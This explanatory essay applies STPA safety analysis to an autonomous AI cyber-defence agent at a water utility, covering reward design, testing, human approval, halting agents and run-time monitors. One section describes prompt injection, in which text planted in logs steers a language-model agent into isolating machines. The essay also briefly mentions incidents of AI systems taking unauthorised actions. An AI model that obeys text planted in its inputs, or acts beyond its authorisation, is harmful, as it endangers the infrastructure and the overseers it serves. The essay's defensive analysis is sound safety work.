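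The simply rewarded agents did better on the network as a whole, but two other results from the same experiment matter more for a water utility. The attacker disrupted the network's most important server, the one most like the utility's workstation, 0.28 times per attack against these agents and 0.03 times against the others. In the worst 5% of cases, the simply rewarded agents left about 3.1 machines compromised, compared with 2.0 for the others. In the other simulator Bates and colleagues used, which has no such server, the best simple reward gave better results in the worst cases too. With either kind of reward, the utility still needs to check what the agent does to each essential machine.

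### The supplier as a source of causes

Since the supplier chooses the rewards, a missing penalty is also an unsafe control action by the supplier. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. All but two modelled only the system in operation, which leaves out the people who prepared the data and trained the model. The paper's extension of STPA, DeepSTPA, adds the development stages to the control structure, from preparing the data or simulator through training and evaluation to deployment. In its example, an automatic emergency brake for cars, one unsafe control action by the developer is "Incomplete reward function design".

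That entry lacks a context and a hazard. In the utility's format, it would read: "The supplier trains the agent without a penalty for isolating an essential computer that has no backup, while the utility relies on such a computer [H-1, H-3]." The analyst can now look for causes of this action in the same four places. For instance, the supplier may never have received the utility's list of essential computers, which would be faulty feedback.

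DeepSTPA also examines individual layers of the model's neural network. This is probably beyond a water utility, which may not even have access to the model. Qi and colleagues, who developed DeepSTPA, compared it with ordinary STPA on one braking system and rated it more comprehensive, but slower and more complex. They also recommend adding reward signals when an agent receives too few, whereas Bates and colleagues found that detailed rewards often made defence agents worse. They may disagree because a simulated network usually starts out clean, so an agent earns the simple reward often from the beginning. Bates and colleagues do not expect this to hold in every field.

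### Training networks unlike the real one

In the CAGE network described above, the attacker always keeps a foothold in the contractor's part of the network, which nobody defends, so an agent trained there never goes a month without an attack. On a quiet day, most alarms on the utility's network are false, but the agent learned to respond to alarms where an attacker was always present. TTCP includes false alarms, with a 1% chance for each action by an ordinary user, but the mix of true and false alarms will still differ from the utility's.

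Simulated attackers and defenders also take turns, which real attackers do not. Bates and colleagues point out that an attacker may seize a machine and the agent may restore it within one step, so that neither the agent's observation nor its reward shows that anything happened. On a simulated network of 50 machines, agents trained with one of the simple rewards left on average fewer than one machine compromised when the attacker always moved first, but 18 when the order varied at random in both training and testing.

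Lohn and colleagues found in 2023 that agents often struggled when the simulated network changed even slightly, and that it was unclear how to add a device to an agent's responsibilities after training. Later contests try to reduce this problem. For example, CAGE Challenge 4 varies the number of machines in each zone to encourage agents that cope with change. A utility replaces computers all the time, so its analyst should still ask what the agent does with a machine added after training. An experimental method called RL-STPA searches for such scenarios by testing the trained agent.

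The security team can also be wrong about the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* covers a human controller who supervises an AI system, and its list of causes applies to the security team's supervision of the agent. In one, the controller assumes that the developers trained the AI for one goal when the reward expressed another, and the tests did not distinguish between them. Suppose every essential machine in the utility's acceptance test had a backup. An agent that protects essential machines and an agent that ignores them would both pass, because isolating a machine with a working backup does no harm. The team would then let the agent act on the workstation, believing the test had shown this to be safe.

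The same list includes controllers who overestimate what an AI can do, who do not notice that its surroundings have changed, or who relax their precautions after a quiet period that was due only to luck. Another cause is reluctance to switch off a system that the organisation has come to depend on. This reluctance grows over time at the utility, because a team that leaves routine work to the agent gradually loses the ability to manage without it.

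### Text that the agent takes for an instruction

A language-model agent has a further weakness because it receives both its instructions and the logs it examines as text. Outsiders write some of the text in those logs, such as email subject lines and file names. If that text resembles an instruction, the model may act on it. Prompt injection is the deliberate use of this weakness.

The agent can take an unsafe action even without an attacker. A technician might have written in a maintenance record last year, "If this alarm comes back, disconnect the machine at once," referring to an office printer. The agent finds the note while investigating an alarm on the workstation and follows it, although the rest of its evidence correctly shows that the machine is clean. In Thomas's scheme this is a faulty decision, because another input overrode the correct information the agent already had, and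 a more accurate detector would not have prevented it.

A playbook cannot make this mistake, because it reads only the fields its author specified. A learned policy that receives only numbers cannot follow a written instruction either. However, Lohn and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can manipulate the inputs of agents trained by reinforcement learning to steer their decisions.

### The same causes on purpose

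So far the analyst has treated the causes as accidents. Young and Leveson's STPA-Sec keeps the steps of STPA but has the analyst assume that an intelligent adversary may bring about any of these causes deliberately. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent.

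The analyst therefore goes back through her four rows. An attacker may influence the agent's decision by corrupting its training data or by planting text for it to read. He may falsify its feedback or flood it with alarms. He may forge or block commands on their way to the machines. Lohn and colleagues mention this danger for agents that make decisions remotely from the machines they protect, as the utility's agent does from the data server. He may also disconnect the workstation himself, without involving the agent.

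The agent itself sometimes causes the harm an attacker wants. An intruder who wants to blind the operators can succeed without taking over their workstation if the agent mistakes the clean workstation for an infected one, because the agent has the authority to disconnect it and will do so within minutes. The faster the agent can isolate machines, the more it helps the intruder.

The earlier calculation also doesn't hold for deliberate false alarms. Suppose that for one hour each day the tank is low enough to make an isolation dangerous. Accidental false alarms reach the workstation about once a month at random times, so one should fall in the dangerous hour about every two years. An attacker can wait for that hour, so the utility would learn almost nothing from its records of past false alarms about how often an attacker might succeed.

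Walsh and colleagues suggest that fixing a flaw may prevent both the accident and the attack. This is often true, as when the operators get a second view of the plant, but some measures protect only against accidental failures. For example, two independent detectors would seldom both raise a false alarm about the same clean machine by accident, but an attacker who understands them could try to deceive both.

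### Finding scenarios in a wargame

A utility's staff may find it hard to think like an attacker. In March 2026, Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute reported on a wargame in which two opposing teams both used systems theory. The wargame concerned a swarm of surveillance drones that guards the perimeter of a base under one human operator, with a language-model agent among its controllers. The method would carry over to network defence.

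The defending team worked through STPA-Sec in the usual way and chose its protections. The attacking team, which did not know how the system was built, chose the losses it wanted to cause and then worked out which functions any such system must have, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and reporting intruders. From these it derived unsafe control actions and attacks that might produce them. Every function the attackers inferred existed in the real design. The two teams named the same four losses, but the defenders ranked loss of life first and the attackers ranked loss of sensitive information first. The attackers listed one hazard that the defenders had missed, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

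They proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. One attack, which disguised enemies as friendly troops, failed because the defenders had planned markers to identify their own side. Another succeeded by showing the drone something ambiguous. The drone was designed to investigate unclear signals, so it left its route and missed the real intruder. The attacker exploited a correct response, as he would by provoking the utility's agent.

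Some of the results seem to be judgements about the design rather than physical trials, since Walsh and colleagues marked one attack as needing practical testing. No attacking team worked without systems theory, so the exercise cannot show how much the theory contributed. It does show that a competent team using only STPA-Sec did not anticipate about half of what its opponents thought of. The utility could repeat the exercise at little cost by giving a few outsiders its list of losses and asking how they would make the agent cause one.

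### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, staff at CrowdStrike released a faulty update to a security product, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The accident is relevant because the utility's control structure contains the same link from a supplier to security software with extensive power over the customer's machines, although the accident involved no attack or autonomous agent.

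CrowdStrike published a root cause analysis that August. Its software on each computer, the Falcon sensor, runs partly in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends the sensor small configuration files that describe new kinds of attack. The July file used 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch had done no harm. The July file required a comparison with the missing value, so the sensor read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

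The unsafe control action (UCA) was CrowdStrike's release of a file that depended on the 21st value while the sensors supplied only 20. Feedback explains much of this. The program that checked files before release worked as if the sensor would supply all 21 values, so it approved the file. Similar files had been released without trouble that spring, which made the mismatch harder to notice. The decision was also flawed, because the company sent the file out widely without first trying it on a small group of customers. Delivery was not at fault, since the sensors received what CrowdStrike had sent.

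An analyst at one of the affected airlines would classify the same accident differently, as a faulty response, because the computers went down although nobody at the airline had ordered them to shut down. Both classifications are correct because each starts from a different controller. The airline's analyst could have written her scenario without knowing anything about CrowdStrike's files.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

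Sorting the causes of an accident is easy once an investigation has found them, so the fit does not prove that STPA would have predicted this one. An analyst working beforehand could hardly have guessed that the 21st value was missing. But the scenario "The supplier releases an update that the workstation's security software cannot process" follows directly from the utility's control structure. Asking how the supplier would detect this problem before the release would have led her to the program that checks the files and to the assumptions built into it.

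## Turning the findings into safety constraints

The analyst inverts an unsafe control action to get a controller constraint, just as she inverted each hazard to get a system-level one. Three of the agent's UCAs show the result:

| Unsafe control action | Controller constraint |
|---|---|
| UCA-2: The agent isolates the workstation while the operators have no other view of the plant | CC-2: The agent must not isolate the workstation while the operators have no other view of the plant |
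| UCA-3: The agent isolates a computer more than TBD minutes after an attacker takes control of it | CC-3: The agent must isolate a computer within TBD minutes of an attacker taking control of it |
| UCA-15: The agent rebuilds a computer before anyone has saved the evidence on it | CC-15: The agent must not rebuild a computer until someone has saved the evidence on it |

This takes a few minutes, but it doesn't make the constraints achievable. An agent with no information about the operators' other views of the plant cannot follow CC-2, and no agent could follow both CC-2 and CC-3 when an attacker controls a workstation that has no backup. The analyst goes back to the loss scenarios to work out what the utility and its supplier have to change.

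### From causes to requirements

A requirement removes one of the causes in a loss scenario or prevents that cause from leading to harm. It may apply to the agent's feedback, tools or training, or to the people around the agent.

| Requirement | Applies to | Cause it addresses | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1: The plant network must report to the agent every minute whether the operators have a second working view of the plant. The agent must treat a missing report as "no". | Feedback | The agent's record of a backup stays at the supplier's default, "yes" | CC-2 |
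| R-2: The isolation tool must not act on an identifier that two computers share. | Tools | A technician copied the workstation's disk to an office computer | SC-3 |
| R-3: The workstation's security software must let plant traffic through when it loses contact with its management server. | Tools | The software blocks all traffic as a precaution | SC-3 |
| R-4: Maintenance staff must tell the security team before a contractor updates the pump software. | People | The update looks like malicious code | CC-2 |
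| R-5: The supplier must penalise isolating an essential computer that has no backup, and must test the agent on networks that contain one. | Training | The rewards treat every computer in a zone alike | CC-2 |
| R-6: Alerts must reach the agent within four minutes of an attacker taking control. | Feedback | The agent's information arrives late | CC-3 |
| R-7: The supplier must train and test the agent against attackers who do not wait their turn. | Training | Attacker and agent alternated in the simulator | CC-3 |
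| R-8: The rebuild program must not start until it has copied the computer's disk and memory to the data server. | Tools | The rewards carry no penalty for destroying evidence | CC-15 |

In the scenarios behind R-2 and R-3, the operators lose their view even though the agent never orders the workstation's isolation. An analyst who derived requirements only from the agent's constraints would have missed both requirements. R-8 addresses a flaw in training by changing the rebuild program. The supplier could also add the missing penalty, but that would only make the agent less likely to destroy evidence, whereas the rebuild program can prevent it. R-4 is the weakest of the eight requirements because it relies on somebody remembering to make a phone call.

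Each requirement should lead back to a loss. For R-1 the full line is:

- L-2: interrupted water supply
- H-3: operators cannot see or override the plant or the agent
- SC-3: operators must be able to see and override the plant and the agent
- UCA-2: the agent isolates the workstation while the operators have no other view of the plant
- CC-2: the agent must not do so
- Loss scenario: the agent's record shows a backup that does not exist, because nobody changed the supplier's default
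- R-1: the plant network must report every minute whether a second view works

A network engineer who wants to remove the status report can follow the line upwards and see that the town's water depends on it. The line also shows that, because the utility has no second view, the report will always be "no" and the agent will never isolate the workstation. That satisfies CC-2 but lets any attacker stay on the workstation.

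### Seven design choices, strongest first

Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to controlling it, and controlling it to warning people about it. For the defence agent, this preference gives roughly seven choices, most of which slow or weaken containment.

The strongest measure is a backup operator workstation, because it removes the context in which the agent has no safe command. The backup needs its own connection to the industrial controllers, and preferably different software and passwords, since an attacker who can compromise one of two identical machines can probably compromise both. The backup also improves containment, because the agent can isolate the first workstation once the operators have moved to the other. The utility has to pay for the extra machine and defend it.

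The utility can also bar the agent from taking certain actions. For example, the agent has no good reason to isolate the data server it runs on. The utility should remove the permission in the tool itself, because a written instruction works only if the agent follows it. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly tells organisations not to rely on the safety features built into an AI model. However, an attacker on a machine the agent cannot isolate stays there until a person removes him. If he learns which machines are exempt, he will prefer them.

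An action can expire unless somebody renews it. If the isolation tool runs the timer, expiry limits UCA-4, in which the agent keeps a clean computer isolated. However, an infected computer will also reconnect if nobody looks at it before the timer runs out.

Making actions reversible is weaker, because somebody still has to notice the mistake and undo it. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* suggests disabling unused firewall rules instead of deleting them, which contains an attack just as well. It also gives disabling an account as an example of a change the AI can undo on its own. The utility's agent can't do this because it has no command to re-enable accounts. Adding one would fix UCA-12, in which the operator is locked out all weekend, but a deceived agent could then use it to let an attacker back in.

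Limiting how many machines the agent may isolate at once keeps a faulty detector update from cutting off all 300 office computers, but it doesn't prevent the first mistaken isolation. If the limit is ten and a worm infects forty machines, thirty stay connected until a person raises the limit. The utility also needs a separate limit of one for the two computers from which the security team can override the agent. The isolation tool handles requests one at a time, so it can apply this limit even when the agent decides to isolate both at once.

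Human approval costs whatever time the person takes to answer, and an approver who can't see the tank may approve the wrong thing.

The weakest choice is a warning, such as a message on the operator's screen that the agent will isolate her workstation in two minutes. It delays containment by two minutes and helps only if she reads it and has somewhere else to work. A warning is still worth having alongside a backup, because it gives her time to move.

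### A simple monitor over a learned controller

The utility cannot inspect a learned policy well enough to be sure that it follows CC-2. Run-time assurance removes the need for such inspection by placing a simple monitor between the controller and whatever it controls. The monitor receives the state of the system and the controller's proposed command. It passes safe commands through unchanged and alters or replaces unsafe ones. In Hobbs and colleagues' analysis of a neural network flying one aircraft in formation with another, the monitor handles safety and is completely independent of the network, which pursues the mission.

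A monitor can follow one of three designs. A *filtering* monitor makes small corrections. At the utility, it might cut a two-hour isolation to thirty minutes. A *switching* monitor substitutes a manoeuvre planned in advance, then hands control back. It might block office traffic to the workstation and phone the operator instead of isolating the machine. A *latched* monitor keeps control until a stated condition is met. It might suspend the agent's power to isolate anything until the security team restores it.

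The flight test uses a filter, which chooses the permitted command closest to the one the network wanted:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x, u) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

- *u*<sub>des</sub> is the command the network wants to give, and *u*<sub>safe</sub> is the one the aircraft receives.
- *x* is the current state, such as the positions and speeds of both aircraft.
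- Each *BC<sub>i</sub>* is a barrier constraint, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the command keeps the aircraft within one safety limit.

The barrier constraints have to cover predicted states as well as the current one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum safe distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. A similar problem can arise with a water tank. Suppose the utility's operators set the limit missing from SC-1 at 20 minutes, the time the tank would take to run dry at peak demand. A monitor that checked only the current level would allow a 30-minute isolation, because the level is safe when the isolation begins, but the tank would run dry 10 minutes before it ended.

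A filter suits defence commands less well than flight commands. It can make an aircraft turn slightly less sharply, but the agent either isolates a computer or doesn't, so the filter can adjust only the duration or breadth of a block. A switching monitor is probably the better choice for the workstation.

Hobbs and colleagues used STPA to look for unsafe control actions between the ground station, the lead aircraft and the aircraft flown by the network, and among the parts inside the network-flown aircraft. Their results include safety requirements and a set of "soft" constraints, desirable but not compulsory, for training the network. Their design backs up the monitor with a separate set of safety trips, which switch off the experimental controls if the aircraft leaves a restricted part of its normal flying range. As a further backup, a human pilot can take over at any time, and the restricted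 range leaves him room to recover. The flight test was hypothetical, so the analysis identifies what such a design needs but gives no evidence of how well the monitor would perform.

The utility could enforce CC-2 and CC-15 with a monitor, because a simple program can check whether a second view works or whether a copy of the disk exists. It could not enforce CC-3 this way, because correcting an agent that fails to isolate a compromised computer would require a detector at least as good as the agent's. The monitor also needs its own source of information. Hobbs and colleagues list common-cause scenarios in their results, and R-1 could easily create one at the utility. If its status report wrongly shows a working backup, the agent requests the isolation and a monitor that relies on the same report allows it.

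### A time budget for approval

Whether a person can approve an isolation in advance depends on how fast the intruder moves. In the utility's example, an intruder on an office computer needs 15 minutes to reach the plant network. Detection takes 4 minutes, and deciding and acting take 1. The time left for approval is

$$15 - 4 - 1 = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

The security team's analysts may take 25 minutes to answer. If the agent waited for their approval, it would isolate the computer at minute 30, and the intruder could by then have spent 15 minutes on the plant network. The agent therefore has to isolate the computer at minute 5, without prior approval, and the isolation expires after 30 minutes unless an analyst renews it. Even the slowest answer then arrives about five minutes before the isolation expires.

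If nobody answers, the computer reconnects and the intruder carries on. The agent needs another 5 minutes to detect and isolate him, which gives him 10 minutes in total. A second expiry would give him the full 15. The utility should therefore let a computer's isolation expire only once without a human decision. The second isolation should last until somebody has looked at the machine. At worst, an employee loses some working time.

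The budget also supplies the limit missing from CC-3, which is 15 minutes for an office computer, less a safety margin. The 15-minute figure is an estimate and may become outdated. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, NCSC believes attackers using AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes. If the intruder needed only 8 minutes, the agent could still act in time, but an approver would have 3 minutes. If the intruder needed only 4 minutes, the agent would also be too late, and the utility would have to rely on the firewall between its networks.

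The operator workstation needs a different rule because it is already on the plant network, so an intruder there doesn't need to move any further. Isolating it before an analyst answers is also far more harmful, because the operators immediately lose their view of the plant and no expiry time works. A 30-minute isolation is longer than the 20 minutes the tank may have, and the chlorine dose could go wrong even sooner. An isolation short enough to protect the tank may expire before an analyst answers, which would reconnect the attacker.

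The operator on duty should be the approver for this machine, because she is in the control room at three in the morning and can answer within a minute or two. Once the utility has a backup workstation, the agent warns her to move to it. The agent isolates the first workstation when she confirms, or after two minutes if she doesn't reply and the backup is working.

Until then, the agent leaves the workstation connected and blocks traffic from the office network, except for logins and its own commands. It rings the operator and the security team, and the operator sends a colleague to read the gauges at the tank and work the pumps by hand. The colleague's readings give her another view of the plant, so she can approve isolating the workstation without breaking CC-2. He should go even if her screen looks normal, because an attacker on the workstation could be falsifying it.

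Under this interim rule, the utility accepts H-2 until the colleague reaches the tank. The malicious code may already have received its commands, and an intruder with an operator's password might get through the login exception. The utility should record this as a known risk, along with who accepted it and perhaps the cost of the backup workstation.

### NCSC's framework for rating defensive actions

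In September 2026 NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically*, in which Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, sets out a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, lists the framework's five factors as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The aim is to automate the lowest-risk actions first. ITPro notes that these actions often advise a human and change nothing directly.

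Chismon points out that an attacker's program gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works, while defensive work often has no such signal. Defensive work also takes place on the live systems it is meant to protect, where a bad firewall rule can do as much damage as an intruder. He remarks that some board members would see little difference between the two.

The utility might rate isolation like this:

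| Factor | CA-1 on an office computer | CA-1 on the workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One computer | One computer |
| Impact | An employee cannot work | Operators cannot see the plant |
| Criticality | Low | High |
| Predictability | Good | Good for the network, poor for the plant |
| Reversibility | Reconnect the computer | Reconnect the computer, but the lost water does not return |

The framework would distinguish between the two machines correctly if the person filling it in knew what the workstation does. A security analyst working alone might write "one computer, easily reconnected" in both columns. STPA makes that mistake less likely because the analyst diagrams the workstation as the operators' only path to the pumps before she rates anything.

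Rating actions also leaves out the risk of doing nothing, whereas analysts using STPA examine a withheld command as closely as a given one. A fixed score for "isolate the workstation" misses the effect of a backup, which changes the risk from one day to the next. However, a team could rate every command on every type of machine in an afternoon. A sensible utility would use the rating framework to sort its 309 machines and keep STPA for the nine that matter.

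Chismon concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove deterministically that a "low risk" action is low risk. ITPro reports two of his research questions: whether AI could analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, and whether it could examine a program and identify every network call the program could make. The utility's analyst also lacks proof for her belief that no office computer has a hidden role in running the plant, because she has checked only by asking people.

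### The advice on halting agents

The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, which applies to autonomous agents generally, followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. According to DIGIT, the advice is that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs. STPA allows a more detailed answer than a single level of autonomy for the whole agent. For example, the utility's agent may isolate office computers on its own but needs the operator's consent to isolate the workstation.

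According to Professional Security, NCSC also advises running every agent in a robust sandbox, which controls what the agent can communicate with, and adding safeguards wherever a failure would exceed the organisation's tolerance. The sandbox supports SC-4, which keeps the agent inside its authorised boundary, but a defence agent needs many openings in it because its job is to reach other machines. NCSC also asks organisations to make it easy for outsiders to identify the source of an agent's activity. The utility's analyst could have derived this requirement from L-4, damage to other organisations' systems, but it is missing from her list of eight and she should add it.

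The advice most relevant to H-3 is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt its agents immediately. In STPA, halting the agent is a control action that belongs to the security team, and it can be unsafe in the usual ways:

- The team does not halt the agent while it is isolating healthy machines, because nobody is on duty.
- The team halts the agent while it is containing a real attack.
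- The team halts the agent before it has reconnected the workstation.

In the last case the agent stops but the isolation remains, so requiring it to stop immediately is not enough. The utility also has to decide what happens to commands already in force. Timers in the tools help because they keep running after the agent has stopped. Switching off the data server would be a poor way to halt the agent, because the security team needs the logs and clean images stored there.

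Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a software security company, asks in Professional Security who would shut the agent down at 2 a.m. Under the joint guidance from NCSC and its partners, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, organisations should decide this before deployment, along with who monitors the agent and who reviews incidents. At the utility, the people able to shut it down should include the operator on duty, who can currently only telephone the security team.

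### How much approval is workable

Chismon argues that a human must weigh and answer for each defensive action because the damage from a mistake is so large and success is so hard to measure. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners goes further and limits agentic AI to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this limit would rule out most of the work a utility buys a defence agent to do.

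Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, argue that approval at the moment of action cannot work when safety requires a response faster than people can judge. They call this mismatch the governance latency gap. In their example, a smart grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, but authorising that step takes minutes or longer. People must therefore set limits on the system's actions in advance and check its conduct afterwards from the logs.

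The case for machine-speed defence rests on a stylised scenario, and its proponents accept that fully agentic defence is largely conceptual. They also report that current practice forbids automated systems from changing safety-critical parts, such as the logic of the relays that protect the grid, without human authorisation. Their proposal therefore leaves a person in charge of equipment whose failure would hurt people.

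The NCSC's own plans are less cautious than Chismon. Its proposed Cyber Shield would include AI that system owners authorise to make significant changes in real time, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, and Computer Weekly describes agents that would not necessarily need human intervention to defend systems. The agency's position probably depends on timing. In later advice on automated attack tools, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, it expects agentic defence to become the best answer once the programmes have matured.

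Security vendors mostly favour a compromise between automated action and human approval. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs proposes that organisations approve whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with tested ways to undo them, and keep individual approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, thinks human-speed operations will struggle against automated attackers, but warns that in industrial and medical systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. These opinions come from companies with an interest in the outcome, and none includes measurements of how long approval takes or how often approvers are right.

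Much of the disagreement depends on facts that differ from one machine to the next, so Chismon's rule and the machine-speed argument can both be right within one building. Approval works where a competent person can answer before the attacker gets through, and the time budget shows where that is possible. It is impossible for the substation, and for the utility's office computers the answer would come 15 minutes too late, so Krell's approval in advance is the realistic choice for those computers. Approval works at the workstation because the person sitting there knows the plant.

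Approval can fail even when there is time for it. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* warns that approvers tend to trust an AI's proposals too readily, and recommends having someone recheck a sample of what they approve. It also advises leaders to budget time for approvals. If each of the utility's 15 or so daily alarms takes ten minutes to check properly, the checks take about two and a half hours of an analyst's day, mostly on false alarms. A tired analyst will be tempted to approve proposals without checking them.

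## Checking that the constraints hold

The utility's analyst can find many gaps before anyone runs a test, because the lists from each step of STPA have to match. Every hazard needs a system-level safety constraint, and every unsafe control action (UCA) needs a controller constraint. Every loss scenario needs a requirement and a test to show whether it works.

### The check on paper

Thomas (2020) writes controller constraints in a fixed form, stating that a controller shall or shall not provide a certain command in a certain context. If the analyst writes the UCAs in a matching form, a short program can compare the two lists and report any UCA without a constraint. The utility's hazards and UCAs pass this check, but some of its loss scenarios do not.

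| Finding | What should follow | What the analyst has |
|---|---|---|
| H-3: operators cannot see or override the plant or the agent | System-level constraint | SC-3 |
| UCA-2: the agent isolates the workstation while the operators have no other view | Controller constraint | CC-2 |
| Scenario: the agent's record of a backup stays at the supplier's default | Requirement and test | R-1 and a test |
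| Scenario: a technician copied the workstation's disk to an office computer | Requirement and test | R-2, but no test |
| Scenario: the agent follows an old note in a maintenance record | Requirement and test | Nothing |
| Scenario: the supplier releases an update that the workstation's security software cannot process | Requirement and test | Nothing |

The analyst found the last two causes herself, but none of her eight requirements prevents either. She could address the old note by requiring the isolation tool to refuse to isolate an essential machine unless the detector's own reading shows a compromise, since a note cannot change that reading. She could address the faulty update by requiring the security team to test each update on a few office computers before it reaches the workstation.

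In UCA-12, the agent leaves an operator's account disabled after the attacker has lost access to it. CC-12 forbids this, but the agent can't comply because it has no command to re-enable an account. A program that checks the table for empty cells would miss this problem, since UCA-12 has a constraint listed. Somebody has to read each constraint and check whether the controller can follow it.

The analyst should also trace each requirement back up to a loss scenario. One requirement, which the utility took from NCSC's advice, is that outsiders can identify the source of the agent's activity. No loss scenario leads to it, so the analyst can now write the missing one, in which a neighbouring company notices strange traffic from the agent and doesn't know whom to ring to stop it.

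One aim of Thomas's (2025) formal structure for scenarios is to find gaps, but checking links between the hazards already on the list cannot reveal a missing hazard.

### From a constraint to a test

Leveson and Thomas include test cases among the uses of STPA's results. Suppose the utility has bought the backup workstation and wants to test CC-2, which forbids the agent to isolate the main workstation while the operators have no other view of the plant. The test needs four parts:

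- **Starting state:** The operators are using the main workstation. The backup has lost its connection to the industrial controllers, and the status reports that R-1 requires have stopped. The last report was "yes". The tank holds enough water for 20 minutes at peak demand.
- **Attack:** An automated attacker on an office computer uses a stolen password to run malicious code on the main workstation.
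- **Pass condition:** The workstation stays connected to the industrial controllers until the operator confirms that she has another view. Within five minutes of the attack, the agent also blocks office traffic to the workstation, except for logins and its own commands.
- **Measured quantities:** The number of seconds for which the operators have no current plant readings, and the time from the attack to the block.

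Without the five-minute limit, an agent that did nothing would pass. The measured times are also useful when the agent passes. If the block takes two minutes this month and nearly five next month, the engineers can look for the reason before the agent fails the test.

The testers should measure the loss of readings at the operators' screen rather than in the agent's log, which records the commands the agent sent. Leveson and Thomas point out that controllers often wrongly assume an earlier command took effect.

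One test covers only one starting state. The context table for CA-1 has six distinct rows, and each supplies at least one more test. For instance, when the workstation is compromised and the backup works, the agent must give the operator time to move before isolating the workstation. The analyst should also repeat the test with a status report that arrives on time but is false.

### Simulator, real software, live network

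The utility can run this test thousands of times in a simulator, varying the tank level, the infected machine and the time of the attack. The results show how the agent responds to the simulator's alerts. They can't show that a real attack would produce those alerts or that the isolation tool works, because the designers decided both when they wrote the simulator.

Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents in a simulator, then tested them in 134 two-hour runs on an emulated network of 37 virtual machines running real operating systems and security software. They found several problems that a simulator could easily have hidden. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the researchers' software counted each defence as active as soon as the agent sent the command. Their first version of the command that blocks a machine's traffic also blocked its alerts. The simulated employees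 switched machines back on after the agent had turned them off, until the researchers removed that ability. Real employees would probably do the same, so a utility should keep that ability in its tests.

In some early rounds the automated attacker malfunctioned, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed the mistake only when they compared the results with those of an agent that did nothing. After that, they began each day by running the attacker without a defender to confirm that its attacks worked.

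The agent that did nothing also put the other results in perspective. The researchers gave each run a cost, which combined the attacker's access to machines with the availability lost through the defence. These are the average costs with simulated employees at work, and lower is better:

| Defender | Attacker explores widely | Attacker takes the fastest route to one target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
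| Hand-written rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned policy, trained without false alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned policy, trained with false and missed alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Doing nothing scored better on the cost function than any automated defence against the attacker that took the fastest route. The better learned policy was trained with a 1% false alert rate, but the rate in the emulated network was about 3.3% when employees were working. The results for human operators come from only five people, and the ranking depends on how heavily the cost function weighs availability. Even so, a supplier who tested only against the hand-written rule could have reported a clear success.

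On the live network, the utility can let the agent propose commands while analysts decide whether to carry them out. The utility would learn how many false alarms ordinary work produces and how quickly staff respond at night, but little about containment, because attacks are rare and nobody should release malicious code on the machines that run a water plant. Analysts also can't observe the side effects of a command that nobody carries out. The utility could test a few of these commands, for example by isolating the workstation when demand is low and a colleague is standing at the tank.

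An agent can also lose a skill when its setting changes. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) gave two rule-based agents logs of the same ransomware attack in three formats. Both agents detected all five stages in every format. However, one format recorded a program and its network connection in separate rows, and one agent could no longer identify the program responsible for two of the stages. If the utility changed its logging software, its agent might raise correct alarms and then act on the wrong target.

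Cyberwheel, a training environment for defence agents, reduces such mismatches by using one description of the network for both simulation and emulation. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), results from environments like this still depend on the chosen scenarios and on assumptions about the detectors.

### Searching a learned policy for weaknesses

Each test so far starts from a cause the analyst has already thought of. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to look for unknown causes in a policy learned by trial and error. It keeps the usual losses, hazards and constraints, but replaces the control structure with the phases of the task, because a neural network has no separate parts to draw. Engineers train the policy on the whole task, then evaluate it one phase at a time.

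For each phase, the engineers identify unsafe control actions and then disturb the system over set ranges. They add random noise to the sensors, hide up to half the field of view, or delay the readings by up to five frames. They add noise to the actuators or delay them by up to five time steps. They also add wind of up to 40 miles per hour, fog and moving obstacles. They test across a grid of these values, concentrating on the regions that matter most. They use the results to set operating limits and to change the rewards or the training conditions. They then test the retrained policy and repeat the cycle until the policy meets the safety criteria.

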